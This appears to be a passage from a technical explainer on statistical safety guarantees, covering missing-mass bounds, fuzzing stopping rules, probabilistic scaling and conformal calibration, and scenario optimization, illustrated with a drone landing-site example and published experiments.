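With many variables, there may be no margin small enough to keep sites similar to a test site but large enough to cover most of the distribution. Suppose ten variables each vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and a site counts as tested if every variable is within 0.1 of its value at some test site. Each test site then covers at most 0.2^10, or about one ten-millionth, of the distribution, so 3,000 test sites cover at most 0.03%. To cover 95%, the margin would have to be at least 0.22, so that one test site would represent nearly half the range of every variable.

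The company can try 20 radii if it lists them in advance and divides δ among them, which raises the bound only from 4.6% to 5.1%. But it can't tell from the missing mass alone which radius is meaningful. That depends on how far safety extends from a tested site, and determining this distance requires an assumption about how smooth the safety boundary is. The company could also replace the balls around test sites with a single enclosing region found by optimization.

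### When one test site decides the result

Maurer's bounds apply to the sample the company drew. The expected missing mass averages over all the samples it might have drawn, and is harder to estimate. It matters for planning a test campaign or predicting whether another team would get a similar figure.

Maurer constructs a case in which a single test site can determine the missing mass. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of site, each at distance 1.41 from every other, and one rare, plain kind at distance 1 from all of them. This requires a space with very many dimensions. Let r be 1.2, and let the plain kind be just common enough to appear in half of all samples of 3,000. If the sample contains a plain site, every possible site is within r of it and the missing mass is zero. Otherwise the test sites cover only their own kinds and the plain kind, and the missing mass is about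 99.7%. The expected missing mass is about 50%.

In a second world without the plain kind, the missing mass is always at least 99.7%. Half of the samples from the original world contain no plain site, and these can't be distinguished from samples of the second world. Any estimator of the expected missing mass must therefore have a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points or more in at least one of the two worlds. Similar pairs exist for every sample size, so no estimator is accurate for all distributions. Maurer states the minimum error as 25 points. The published proof omits a factor of one half, but the figure is right if the plain kind appears in 75% of samples instead of 50%.

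The example depends on many sites being close to one point but far from each other. Maurer measures this with h, the largest number of test sites that fit in a ball of radius r while lying more than r apart. It acts as an effective dimension of the data at that scale. The value of h is 1 for distinct kinds of input, at most 2 on a line, and at most 5 in a plane. In the million-kind example, h can be as large as the sample size.

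When h is small, the missing mass varies little between samples. Its variance is at most (2E[h] + 4(e − 2)(ln n + 1))/(n − 1), where E[h] is the average of h over samples. With two variables and 3,000 sites, the standard deviation is at most 11 percentage points. Maurer also proves an inequality whose failure probability falls exponentially, but its constants are so large that, at 95% confidence, it is uninformative with fewer than 370,000 sites.

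For D variables with straight-line distance, the general limit on h is 3^D. For ten variables that is about 59,000, which is too large to be useful with a sample of 3,000. In practice h can be much smaller, because it depends on the data, not the number of variables. A hundred sensor readings that are all determined by a site's slope and surface may effectively vary in only two dimensions. The company can estimate E[h] from its sample. If it observes h = 5, for example, E[h] is at most 22 at 95% confidence. But when h is large, computing it is probably intractable.

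### Undiscovered failures in software

Software testers use these estimates to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Marcel Böhme proposed the approach in *STADS* (2018), which treats each path through the program as a species. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input reveals a new species, and it is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new vulnerability. After 100 hours of one campaign, a simple estimate of the discovery probability was about 2 in 100 million, so a tester could expect to run about 50 million more inputs before finding another path.

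The Good–Turing estimate can be far too high when the species are blocks of code, because one run visits many blocks. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th run enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability of a discovery jumps from 0.04 to 10.21. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one block seen exactly once, which gives an estimate of 3 in 100.

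They tested this count on eight programs, repeating each 24-hour campaign 20 times. In one campaign on the font library Freetype2, 425 blocks had each appeared exactly once, all within 59 runs. When the fuzzer made as many runs again, 58 of the new runs reached code that had not been reached in the first 24 hours. Across the eight programs, the median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. The table shows how many minutes passed before the discovery probability fell below a threshold, and when a tester relying on each estimate would have stopped.

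| Program | Threshold | Actual time | Good–Turing | Lee and Böhme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 355.9 | 7.2 |
| Freetype2 | 1 in 10,000 | 92.6 | 354.6 | 92.2 |
| Libpng | 1 in a million | 63.7 | 95.7 | 87.0 |
| Libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 780.7 | 567.2 |

Most newly reached code contains no bug, so even an accurate discovery probability overstates the risk of failure. On four programs with known bugs, the average error of Lee and Böhme's estimate was between 38 and 348 times the true probability of finding a new bug, compared with between 124 and 3,557 times for Good–Turing.

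If no run has failed and the runs are independent, the rule of three gives a much lower figure than the discovery estimate. For the Freetype2 campaign, it bounds the failure probability at 3/n, while the discovery estimate is 59/n. For the drone company, the figures are 0.10% for harm and 4.6% for unfamiliar sites. The discovery probability is still useful for measuring how much new behaviour the tests are finding.

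Many fuzzers also break the sampling assumption. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new code and modifies them to create more, so the distribution changes during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias and note that the probability of discovering a given error rises over time. They proposed corrected estimators, but Lee and Böhme found that one of these underestimated the discovery probability by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. Lee and Böhme's own estimator usually overestimated it, typically by a factor of about 30.

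Estimating how much code a fuzzer could ever reach is also difficult. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, report that existing distribution-free estimates can be unstable and are often too high, and that choosing a distribution that fits the data better doesn't improve estimation.

The drone company would introduce adaptive bias of its own if its engineers picked each week's test sites near the previous week's unexpected results. That is a sensible way to find faults, but the company would need to calculate T_m and the binomial bounds from a separate random sample.

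## Setting the acceptance threshold with a calibration set

The company can use labelled sites to choose the lowest threshold that keeps the joint risk within its limit, instead of fixing the threshold before the tests. This is easier to do for the joint risk than for the selective risk, because the joint risk never increases as the threshold rises. Carlevaro and colleagues use this property in a method called probabilistic scaling, which takes the threshold directly from a calibration set.

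### From scores to a threshold

The company trains a classifier by any method and then adds an adjustable offset to its output. A larger offset makes the classifier reject more sites. Carlevaro and colleagues call such a classifier "scalable", and later papers call it "adjustable". As the offset grows, the output must change continuously and always in the same direction. A low enough offset must make the classifier accept any given site, and a high enough one must make it reject that site. Each site then has exactly one offset at which the classifier switches from accepting it to rejecting it. This offset is the site's score, and a higher score means the site looks safer.

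For example, support vector data description is a classifier that encloses the safe training examples in a sphere. Its offset shrinks the sphere, and sites near the centre have the highest scores. For a neural network, the offset is a constant that the company adds to the final output, so the network needs no retraining.

The calibration has four steps:

1. The company draws n sites at random from those its drones will encounter, and surveyors label them. None of these sites may have served in training.
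2. It computes the score of each unsafe site.
3. It sorts these scores from highest to lowest and takes the s-th as the threshold.
4. From then on, the classifier accepts a site only if the site's score is above the threshold.

The accepted inputs form the safety region. If no scores tie, it contains s − 1 of the unsafe calibration sites, because the site that sets the threshold lies on the boundary and counts as rejected. If the calibration set contains fewer than s unsafe sites, the classifier accepts every input.

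Carlevaro and colleagues prove that if n and s satisfy

B(s − 1; n, ε) ≤ δ,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

P(accepted and unsafe) ≤ ε.

Here B is the same binomial tail as in the bound for failed tests. The safe calibration sites don't affect the threshold, but they count towards n. The training sites may come from anywhere, while the calibration sites must come from the distribution for which the company wants the guarantee.

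### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assigns every site a value V, because the number of unsafe sites in the calibration set is random and would complicate a direct argument. V is the site's score if the site is unsafe, and is lower than any score if it is safe. At threshold t, a site is both unsafe and accepted exactly when V > t, so the joint risk is P(V > t). The n calibration values are independent draws from one distribution, and the threshold is the s-th highest of them.

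Let t* be the lowest threshold at which the joint risk is at most ε. Any threshold at or above t* keeps the joint risk within ε, so the calibration fails only if it produces a threshold below t*. This happens only if fewer than s of the n values are t* or higher. A random site reaches t* with probability at least ε, since otherwise a slightly lower threshold would also have kept the joint risk within ε. The number of calibration sites that reach t* therefore behaves like the number of failures in n tests, each with a failure probability of at least ε. The chance that at most s − 1 sites reach t* is no larger than B(s − 1; n, ε), and the company chose n and s to keep this bound below δ.

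The argument also holds when the calibration set has fewer than s unsafe sites. The s-th highest V then belongs to a safe site, so the threshold is below every score and the classifier accepts everything. This is reasonable because a sample with so few unsafe sites is evidence that they are rare. If 299 random sites are all safe, then at 95% confidence at most 1% of all sites are unsafe, so even a drone that landed anywhere would stay within a 1% limit. The company can still set a higher threshold, which can only lower the joint risk.

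*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) traces this type of guarantee to the "tolerance limits" of Wilks (1941) and Wald (1943), which use sorted samples to set ranges that contain a chosen share of future measurements with a chosen confidence.

### Choosing the rank

With s = 1, the threshold is the highest score of any unsafe calibration site, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. This is the formula for a clean record, so a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes 299 sites, and 3,000 sites give a limit of 0.10%. If the company raises its threshold until the classifier rejects every unsafe calibration site, the coin-toss argument behind that formula no longer holds, but the proof above still holds for the joint risk, provided that the company adjusts nothing else.

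Higher ranks need more sites. The table shows the highest rank that each calibration set allows for a 1% limit at 95% confidence.

| Calibration sites | Highest rank s | Unsafe calibration sites accepted | Average joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 473 | 2 | 1 | 0.42% |
| 628 | 3 | 2 | 0.48% |
| 3,000 | 21 | 20 | 0.70% |

The last column is s/(n + 1), the average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, if scores don't tie and unsafe sites are common enough to fill the ranks. With 299 sites, the company has to aim for a third of its limit to be 95% sure of staying below the limit. With 3,000 sites, it can aim for 0.70%, so it can set a lower threshold and accept more landing sites.

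A higher rank also makes the threshold less dependent on any one site. With s = 1, a single site with a very high score sets the threshold for all the others, whether it is truly unsafe or a safe site that the surveyors mislabelled. With s = 21, the 20 highest-scoring unsafe sites could score even higher without changing the threshold.

Carlevaro and colleagues also give a rule that avoids computing the binomial tail. It sets s to half of εn, rounded up, and requires at least (7.47/ε) · ln(1/δ) calibration cases. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, this gives 2,238 sites and s = 12. The exact condition would allow s = 15 with that many sites, so the simpler rule accepts fewer sites.

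A poor classifier can also obtain the guarantee, but only by rejecting nearly everything. The company may therefore want to calibrate several models and keep the one that accepts the most safe calibration sites. Carlevaro and colleagues illustrate this with 27 versions of a data-description classifier, trained with different amounts of boundary smoothing and different weights on the two kinds of error. As with candidate thresholds, the company has to divide δ among the models. Each must meet a δ of 0.05/27, or 0.19%, which raises the number of sites for s = 1 from 299 to 627. With 3,000 sites, the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.21%. If the company picks its model using separate data, it doesn't have to divide δ among the models.

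### An average guarantee or one for the set in hand

Conformal prediction, the framework behind the prediction sets in Vovk's theorem, sets its threshold in nearly the same way. In the split version, the user trains a model on one part of the data and computes a score for each of the n cases in the other part. A high score means that the true label fits the model badly. For a target error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, with ⌈ ⌉ meaning rounding up. Its rank from the largest score down is α(n + 1), rounded down. With a 1% target, this rank is 3 for 299 cases and 30 for 3,000, compared with 1 and 21 for probabilistic scaling at 95% confidence.

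Conformal prediction can use a higher rank because it offers a weaker guarantee. A new case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of old and new scores, so it lands above the s-th highest calibration score with probability at most s/(n + 1). This bound requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, which is a weaker assumption than independence. However, the probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, while the company has only one calibration set and its drones will use the threshold from that set for years.

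Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, note that if the scores are continuous, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution. The error rate at rank s then follows Beta(s, n + 1 − s), with mean s/(n + 1), and exceeds ε with probability B(s − 1; n, ε). The condition for probabilistic scaling therefore requires at most a fraction δ of this distribution to lie above ε. The same distribution also appears in a more general law for learned classifiers.

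With 299 calibration cases and a 1% target, the error rate of the conformal threshold averages 1%, but it exceeds 1% for 42% of calibration sets and 2.1% for one set in 20. Using 3,000 cases makes the excess smaller but no less common, with the error rate above 1% for 48% of sets and above 1.3% for one in 20. These figures come from the Beta distribution, which gives much tighter limits than a general inequality that Bian and Barber quote from Vovk's 2012 paper. For 3,000 cases, that inequality puts the 95% limit at 3.2% instead of 1.3%.

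Coverage for a particular sample can differ much more from the average when a method doesn't hold back calibration data. Full conformal prediction retrains the model for every possible label of the new case, and the jackknife+ retrains it with each old case left out. For both methods, Bian and Barber construct learning algorithms for which a fraction of almost α of large samples produces intervals that practically never contain the true value. The average guarantee still holds because the other samples produce intervals that almost always contain it. These algorithms are artificial, and at α = 10% the result is uninformative below about 38,000 cases. But it shows that an average guarantee alone can't rule out very poor coverage for the sample in hand.

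### Certifying a classifier that is already fixed

Some researchers have used the stronger form of conformal prediction, which gives a stated confidence for the particular calibration set used, to certify systems that they don't intend to adjust. In the technical note *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) object to this practice in three robotics papers from 2024. In these applications, a test of the fixed system either succeeds or fails, so the score takes only two values, and conformal prediction can output only {success} or {success, failure}. The larger set gives no information because it contains every possible outcome.

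Coppola and Mazo give an example with two calibration tests and a rule that outputs the larger set only if both tests fail. For a risk level of 90%, the theorem guarantees with 81% confidence that the output set contains the next outcome with probability at least 10%. Suppose the true failure rate is 95%. The rule then outputs the larger set for about 90% of samples, which satisfies the guarantee. For the remaining 10% it outputs {success}, and anyone who concludes from this that the failure rate is at most 90% is wrong. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem describes how often the prediction sets are good enough and doesn't estimate the system's failure rate. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson binomial interval instead.

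The certificates can still be numerically right. Suppose an engineer fixes the rank and the risk level beforehand, claims that the risk is at most ε if the output is {success}, and otherwise claims nothing. In the example, the engineer makes a false claim for about 10% of samples, while a confidence of 81% allows 19%. In general, this rule is equivalent to the binomial bound, because the output is {success} if at most s − 1 tests fail, which happens with probability at most B(s − 1; n, ε) when the true risk is above ε.

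The binomial argument is still better to cite, because it also holds when an engineer counts the failures first and computes ε afterwards. The conformal theorem requires the rank and the risk level to be fixed in advance, and the Delft note criticises one of the three papers for deriving them from the calibration data.

The drone company should use the binomial bound if its threshold is fixed. If the company can still adjust the threshold, probabilistic scaling provides a guarantee for the calibrated classifier but does not measure how good the classifier was before calibration.

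### Collisions in vehicle platoons

Carlevaro and colleagues tested their method on simulated platoons, lines of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control. In each of 20,000 runs, the leader of four to nine vehicles braked, and the run counted as a collision if the gap between two neighbours became too small, for example 2 metres. The classifiers had to predict collisions from the initial speeds and gaps, the braking force, the vehicles' weights and the quality of the radio link.

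They trained a support vector machine, a data-description classifier and a logistic regression on 3,000 runs, using nine combinations of settings for each classifier. They then calibrated all 27 models for risk levels of 1%, 5% and 10%, using 10,320, 2,064 and 1,032 runs respectively. Under their simple rule, each of these sizes corresponds to a δ of one in a million and a rank of 52.

The choice of model greatly affects the size of the safety region. At the 1% level, the worst support vector machine accepted 825 of the collision-free calibration runs, while the best logistic regression accepted 5,378 with the same nominal guarantee.

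The measured collision rates are harder to interpret, because 28 of the 81 are above the nominal level. At the 1% level, one support vector machine has a rate of 4%, and all nine logistic regressions have 2%. At the 10% level, another support vector machine has 16%. Test noise can't account for differences this large. If all the remaining runs served as test data, the standard error would be about 0.12 percentage points for a rate of 1% and 0.24 for a rate of 10%.

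The rates also don't match the calibration. With a rank of 52, each region contains 51 calibration runs that ended in a collision. At the 10% level, this is 4.9% of all 1,032 calibration runs, so the measured joint risk should be close to 5%, but it is between 6% and 16%.

The share of collisions among the accepted calibration runs is closer to the measured rate. For the model with the rate of 0.16, the region contains 357 safe runs and 51 collisions, so the share is 12.5%. At the 10% level, 26 of the 27 measured rates are nearer to this share than to 4.9%. The match is worse at the 1% level, where the logistic regressions have a measured rate of 2% but a share of about 0.9%. Carlevaro and colleagues define the measured rate as a joint probability and do not explain the excess, so its cause remains open.

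### Shares of all cases, accepted cases and unsafe cases

The theorem bounds the joint risk, but several papers describe it as bounding a different probability. Carlevaro and colleagues write the joint probability in their formula but describe it as the probability that a case is unsafe given that it lies in the safety region. That is the selective risk, which can be much higher than the joint risk when a classifier accepts few cases. In the platooning test at the 1% level, the support vector machine's safety region contained 825 safe runs and 51 collisions. Those collisions were 0.5% of all calibration runs but 5.8% of the accepted ones.

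Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, write the guarantee as a conditional probability. They simulated 10,000 runs in which 20 small robots crossed a square in opposing streams, and counted a run as unsafe if any robots collided. A support vector machine classified each run from four numbers that summarise how evenly the robots were spread out over time. Before calibration, it accepted 25% of the unsafe runs and rejected 8.4% of the safe ones.

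They then calibrated it for a risk level of 10% by probabilistic scaling and by conformal prediction. The reported accuracies imply that about 40% of the runs were unsafe, which makes it possible to work out the errors as a share of each group:

| | Probabilistic scaling | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe accepted runs, as a share of all runs | 5% | 7% |
| Unsafe accepted runs, as a share of accepted runs | 10% | 12% |
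| Unsafe accepted runs, as a share of unsafe runs | 12% | 17% |
| Rejected safe runs, as a share of safe runs | 26% | 16% |

Both methods kept the joint risk below 10%, as the theory predicts. The conformal version's risk among accepted runs exceeded 10%, so it didn't meet the guarantee as Toscano-Duran and colleagues word it.

Calibration can also loosen a classifier. In a second experiment, where a run counted as unsafe if any robot became stuck, the uncalibrated classifier was stricter than necessary. Probabilistic scaling lowered its threshold, so it accepted 80.1% of safe runs instead of 74.7%, but also 7.3% of unsafe runs instead of 5.3%. In both experiments, the classifier needs the complete run to compute its inputs, so it can't yet predict whether a manoeuvre will be safe before a robot attempts it.

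A similar ambiguity affects a medical example in *A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification* by Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues (2024). They calibrated neural networks on six image tasks, one of which was detecting pneumonia in a set of 5,856 chest X-rays. For this task they chose a risk level of 1%. They describe the result as at most 1% of pneumonia images wrongly labelled as normal, but the theorem limits these errors to 1% of all images. If 5% of the X-rays at a clinic show pneumonia, the network could miss a fifth of those cases and stay within the limit.

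At 95% confidence, the simple rule requires 2,238 X-rays. With the δ of one in a million used in the platooning test, it would require 10,320, which is more than the whole collection.

The same study measured the errors of conformal prediction sets for targets from 1% to 50%. The average error stayed close to the target on five of the six tasks and was far below it on the X-rays. No set contained both labels for the digits, but many did for the other three tasks when the target was low, so the network often gave no usable answer. The cars and trucks were especially difficult, with a false negative rate of 38% before calibration.

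The choice of which class to label "safe" also matters. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification*, looked for connections that attackers hide inside requests to the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. Their 10,000 examples had 12 features describing the sizes of requests and replies and the time between them. They treated the hidden connections, called tunnels, as the "safe" class, so the bound limits how often the system mistakes ordinary traffic for a tunnel but not how often it misses an attack.

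That study uses conformal prediction, so its bound holds on average over calibration sets. For targets from 5% to 50%, the average error stayed within the target for all three types of classifier, but the support vector machine made more errors on ordinary traffic and the data-description classifier made more on tunnels. An overall error rate can hide such differences, so a company that cares about one class should calibrate on that class alone.

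### Warning systems for robots

Feldman and colleagues built a warning system for robots whose safety is hard to define mathematically. It limits the share of unsafe cases in which it fails to raise an alarm. A person watches a robot, usually in simulation, and stops any run that looks unsafe. The system records the robot's state at that moment as an error state. In later runs, it raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance r of a recorded error state, using a distance measure the user chooses.

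The method sets r by comparing the error states with one another, using full conformal prediction. It doesn't need to hold out any of them, which is important when failures are rare. For a chosen ε, at most a fraction ε of future unsafe runs will happen without an alarm, averaged over the samples the user might have collected, as with other conformal guarantees. This holds no matter how well the distance separates safe states from unsafe ones or how common unsafe runs are.

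The number of error states limits how small ε can be. With 25 of them, a new error state is equally likely to take any of 26 places in the ranking, so the smallest achievable ε is 1/26, or about 3.8%. A smaller ε would require the alarm to sound all the time. The guarantee places no limit on false alarms, which depend on how well the distance measure works. Many earlier warning systems instead learned from normal operation and guaranteed a limit on the rate of false alarms.

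The drone company can obtain a limit of this kind for its own calibration set by applying probabilistic scaling to the unsafe sites only. Suppose 300 of its 3,000 sites are unsafe, and it sets the threshold so that the classifier rejects all of them. Then, with 95% confidence, the classifier will accept at most 1.0% of unsafe sites. If a tenth of all sites are unsafe, the joint risk is at most 0.10%. In a city with more unsafe sites of the same kinds, the 1.0% limit would still hold, but the joint risk would rise.

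Feldman and colleagues used their system to predict from camera images when a quadcopter would fail to fly through a gate. They also used it to improve a flight controller. When the planned path came too close to recorded errors, the controller switched to a backup mode and steered towards states known to be safe. They tested this controller in 30 real flights across six navigation tasks and report that it made flying safer.

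The guarantee on missed failures applies to the controller that the person watched. The backup mode changes where the quadcopter flies, so any remaining failures come from a different distribution. Bounding the improved controller's failure rate would require new flights, and even 30 flights without a failure would only support an upper bound of 9.5% at 95% confidence.

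## Scenario optimization: designing a region and bounding its risk from one sample

Probabilistic scaling adjusts one number, the threshold, after another method has trained the classifier. Scenario optimization fits several numbers at once, such as the centre and radius of a circle, and uses the same sample to bound the risk of the result. Calafiore and Campi (2005) laid the groundwork in *Uncertain convex programs*, which concerns designs that must work under uncertain conditions.

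### Sampled cases as constraints

An engineer who wants a design to work in every possible condition faces infinitely many constraints, one for each condition. In scenario optimization, the engineer draws n random conditions, called scenarios, and finds the best design that works in all of them.

In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) cancel noise in a system with uncertain parameters. They drew 5,206 possible sets of parameters by computer and chose the two filter settings that gave the lowest worst-case noise level across them. With a δ of one in ten billion, the noise exceeds that level for at most 1% of possible parameter sets. The same mathematics applies to the drone company, although it has to survey its scenarios instead of simulating them.

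The basic theory requires the problem to be convex. This means that if two designs satisfy a constraint, so does every design on the straight line between them, and that the function being minimized has no local minimum worse than its global minimum. Finding the smallest circle around a set of points is a convex problem whose three variables are the centre's two coordinates and the radius.

### Support samples

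A support sample is a sampled case whose removal would change the design. If the company draws the smallest circle around its test sites, removing a site from the interior does not change the circle. Only two or three sites on the edge determine it.

In general, a convex problem with d variables has at most d support samples. This follows from Helly's theorem: if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d-dimensional space share a point, then all the sets have a point in common.

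Suppose a problem had d + 1 support samples. For each one, we take the set of designs that satisfy its constraint and those of all the non-support samples. These sets and the set of designs better than the chosen one make d + 2 convex sets. If we leave out one support sample's set, the others share a point, because removing that sample allows a better design. If we leave out the set of better designs, the others share the chosen design. By Helly's theorem, all d + 2 sets then share a point. That design would satisfy every constraint and be better than the chosen one, which is impossible because the chosen design is already the best one that satisfies them all.

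### The bound

If a new case violates the design built from the first n cases, solving the problem again with all n + 1 gives a different design, so the new case is a support sample of the enlarged set. At most d of the n + 1 cases are support samples, and the new case is as likely to be one as any other. The average probability of a violation is therefore at most d/(n + 1).

Campi and Garatti prove a bound for the sample in hand in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. If V is the probability that a new case violates the design, then

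P(V > ε) ≤ B(d − 1; n, ε),

where B is the binomial tail used for failed tests. The bound is therefore the same as for a fixed classifier that failed d − 1 of its n tests. With one variable it reduces to the formula for a clean record.

The proof starts with problems that always have exactly d support samples. Let α be the violation probability of a design made from only d samples. In a larger sample of m, those d are the support samples exactly when the other m − d satisfy the design, which has probability (1 − α)^(m − d). Each of the C(m, d) groups of d samples is equally likely to be the support, so the average of (1 − α)^(m − d) must be 1/C(m, d). This holds for every m ≥ d, and the only distribution of α that fits all these averages is P(α ≤ a) = a^d. Adding up the cases with α above ε gives exactly B(d − 1; n, ε). Campi and Garatti show that the violation probability can only be lower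 in problems with fewer support samples.

The formula does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) demonstrate this in *The scenario approach* with simulated patients. They predict the severity of a disease from a simple measurement, using the narrowest straight band that contains 100 patients. The band has three variables: slope, height and width. With a probability of 99.92%, its risk is below 11%. They repeated this 1,000 times with a curved relationship between the measurement and the disease, and again with a straight one. A straight band is a poor choice of shape for the curved relationship, so it was much wider and less useful there, but its risk had the same distribution in both cases and the guarantee remained valid.

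A simple sample size that always suffices is

n ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d).

For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the simple formula gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 samples, while the exact binomial condition requires 643. Each extra variable adds 2/ε samples under the simple formula, which is 40 here. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti's bound requires 2,942 samples, compared with 8,675 under an earlier bound.

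### A circle around the tested sites

Suppose the company describes each site by its slope and clearance, scaled to comparable units, and draws the smallest circle that encloses a sample of 500 sites. With d = 3, the probability that a new site falls outside this circle is at most 2.2%, with 99.9% confidence. If the company uses all 3,000 sites, the bound is 0.21% at 95% confidence, the same as for two failures in 3,000 tests.

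The tested region in the missing-mass calculation is a union of balls, one around each test site, so it has gaps where no site is nearby. The circle covers those gaps too. If the sites form two clusters, flat rooftops and steep gardens, the circle contains the empty space between them, where a new site would be unlike anything tested.

With many features, the single region covers more of the distribution than separate regions around each site. A ball in ten dimensions has 11 variables, so with 3,000 sites we can be 95% confident that at most 0.56% of new sites fall outside it. In the earlier example with ten evenly spread variables, the regions around 3,000 sites covered at most 0.03% of the distribution. But such a ball is so large that being inside it is little evidence that a site resembles a tested one.

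The 2.2% also doesn't bound the probability of an unsafe landing, because the company drew the circle without using safety labels. A frozen pond in the middle of it counts as inside. To get such a bound, the company has to include the labels in the constraints.

### Which error the bound covers

The theorem bounds the probability that a new case violates its constraint, so its meaning depends on what the constraint requires. The same circle-drawing can produce three different guarantees:

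| Design | Constraint | Probability bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest circle around all sites | Every site is inside | A new site is outside |
| Smallest circle around the safe sites | Every safe site is inside | A new site is safe and outside |
| Largest circle around a fixed centre that excludes the unsafe sites | Every unsafe site is outside | A new site is unsafe and inside |

If the drones land only inside the circle, the second design limits how often they reject a safe site. It does not limit how often they accept an unsafe one, even though a circle around safe examples may look like a safety region. Only the third design bounds the joint risk. It has one variable, the radius, so 3,000 sites give a bound of 0.10% at 95% confidence. This is probabilistic scaling with rank 1, with sites scored higher the closer they are to the centre. The company must choose the centre without using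 the 3,000 sites.

A support vector machine gives a fourth kind of guarantee. In its basic form, it separates two classes with a straight boundary and keeps a margin on either side that contains no examples. For ten features it has 11 variables (ten weights and an offset), so the bound from 3,000 sites is again 0.56%. It applies to the probability that a new site falls on the wrong side of the boundary or inside the margin. Such sites include all misclassified ones, and those include every unsafe site that is accepted, so 0.56% also bounds the joint risk, though perhaps loosely.

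When classes overlap, as real ones usually do, no boundary satisfies every constraint. The soft-margin version of the machine lets examples violate their constraints but penalizes the violations. Garatti and Campi analyse such designs in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*. They warn that the share of violations in the sample can be a badly misleading estimate of the true risk, because the optimizer favours designs that few of the sampled cases violate. Their bound counts every violated sample as part of the design's complexity, along with the other samples needed to reproduce the design. It doesn't require convexity, and it belongs to a family of bounds that use the complexity observed after training instead of the number of variables. A neural network needs a bound of this kind because its training problem isn't convex and it often has more weights than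 there are samples.

### The Guaranteed Error Machine

Campi (2010) built a classifier around the idea of support samples in *Classification with guaranteed probability of error*. The Guaranteed Error Machine, or GEM, answers "0", "1" or "unknown". The user chooses a number k in advance, and the algorithm builds regions one at a time:

1. It takes one labelled example as the base and fits a large region around it that contains no remaining example with the opposite label.
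2. It gives the whole region the label of the base and removes the examples inside from further consideration.
3. It records the examples on the edge, which stopped the region from growing, as active.
4. It takes the farthest of the newly active examples as the next base and repeats the process until there are k active examples or no examples remain to classify.

A new input gets the label of the first region that contains it. If no region does, the answer is "unknown". The algorithm starts with ellipsoids, which can have many active examples each. As the total number of active examples approaches k, it switches to spheres and finally to spheres centred on the base, which have only one active example each.

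If GEM gives a new input the wrong label, that input lies in a region of the opposite class. If it had been in the sample, it would have been an active example, because it would have stopped that region from growing so far. The sample has n − 1 examples apart from the first base, and the new input makes n. At most k of these can be active, so the average probability of a wrong answer is at most k/n. Campi also proves that the probability of a wrong answer exceeds ε for at most a fraction B(k − 1; n − 1, ε) of samples. For the drones, n = 3,000 and k = 21 limit this probability to 1% at 95% confidence.

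This limit covers all wrong answers, whether GEM calls an unsafe site safe or a safe site unsafe. It therefore also bounds the joint risk, but unlike the separate limits of Kalan and colleagues, it doesn't let the company trade one type of error for the other.

GEM needs the option to abstain. Campi cites a theorem of Luc Devroye that for any classification method that must always answer, and any sample size, there is a distribution for which the error exceeds 5% with a probability of about 45% or more. The labels might follow no pattern, and then no sample helps with new inputs. The drone classifier avoids this problem for the joint risk because it can reject every site, and a rejection never adds to that risk.

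A low error limit doesn't make GEM's answers reliable, however, since the limit is on wrong answers as a share of all inputs. The difference is large in Campi's results on a public dataset for diagnosing diabetes. He trained GEM on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, ten times over:

| k | Wrong | Correct | Unknown | Wrong, as a share of all cases | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
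| 10 | 9 | 27 | 724 | 1.2% | 25% |
| 50 | 49 | 110 | 601 | 6.4% | 31% |
| 150 | 158 | 358 | 244 | 20.8% | 31% |
| 250 | 241 | 519 | 0 | 31.7% | 32% |

The error rates in the fifth column agree well with the theory, which gives averages of at most 1.4%, 7.2%, 21.7% and 36.1%. But as k fell from 250 to 50, GEM made fewer errors almost entirely because it answered less often, and the share of its answers that were wrong stayed about the same. Abstaining helped more on a dataset of breast tumours, where that share fell from 4.6% when GEM classified every case to 1.7% at the smallest k.

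If the company tries every example as the first base and keeps the one that leaves the fewest unknowns, it has to multiply the probability of a false bound by n.

### Discarding constraints

A single unusual case can spoil a scenario design. One site with a faulty slope reading could double the radius of the enclosing circle, and one unsafe site near the centre could shrink an acceptance region to almost nothing. The company may then want to drop a few constraints and solve the problem again.

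Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014) give a bound for this in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*. If the design drops r samples and violates all of them, the probability that its risk exceeds ε is at most

C(r + d − 1, r) · B(r + d − 1; n, ε).

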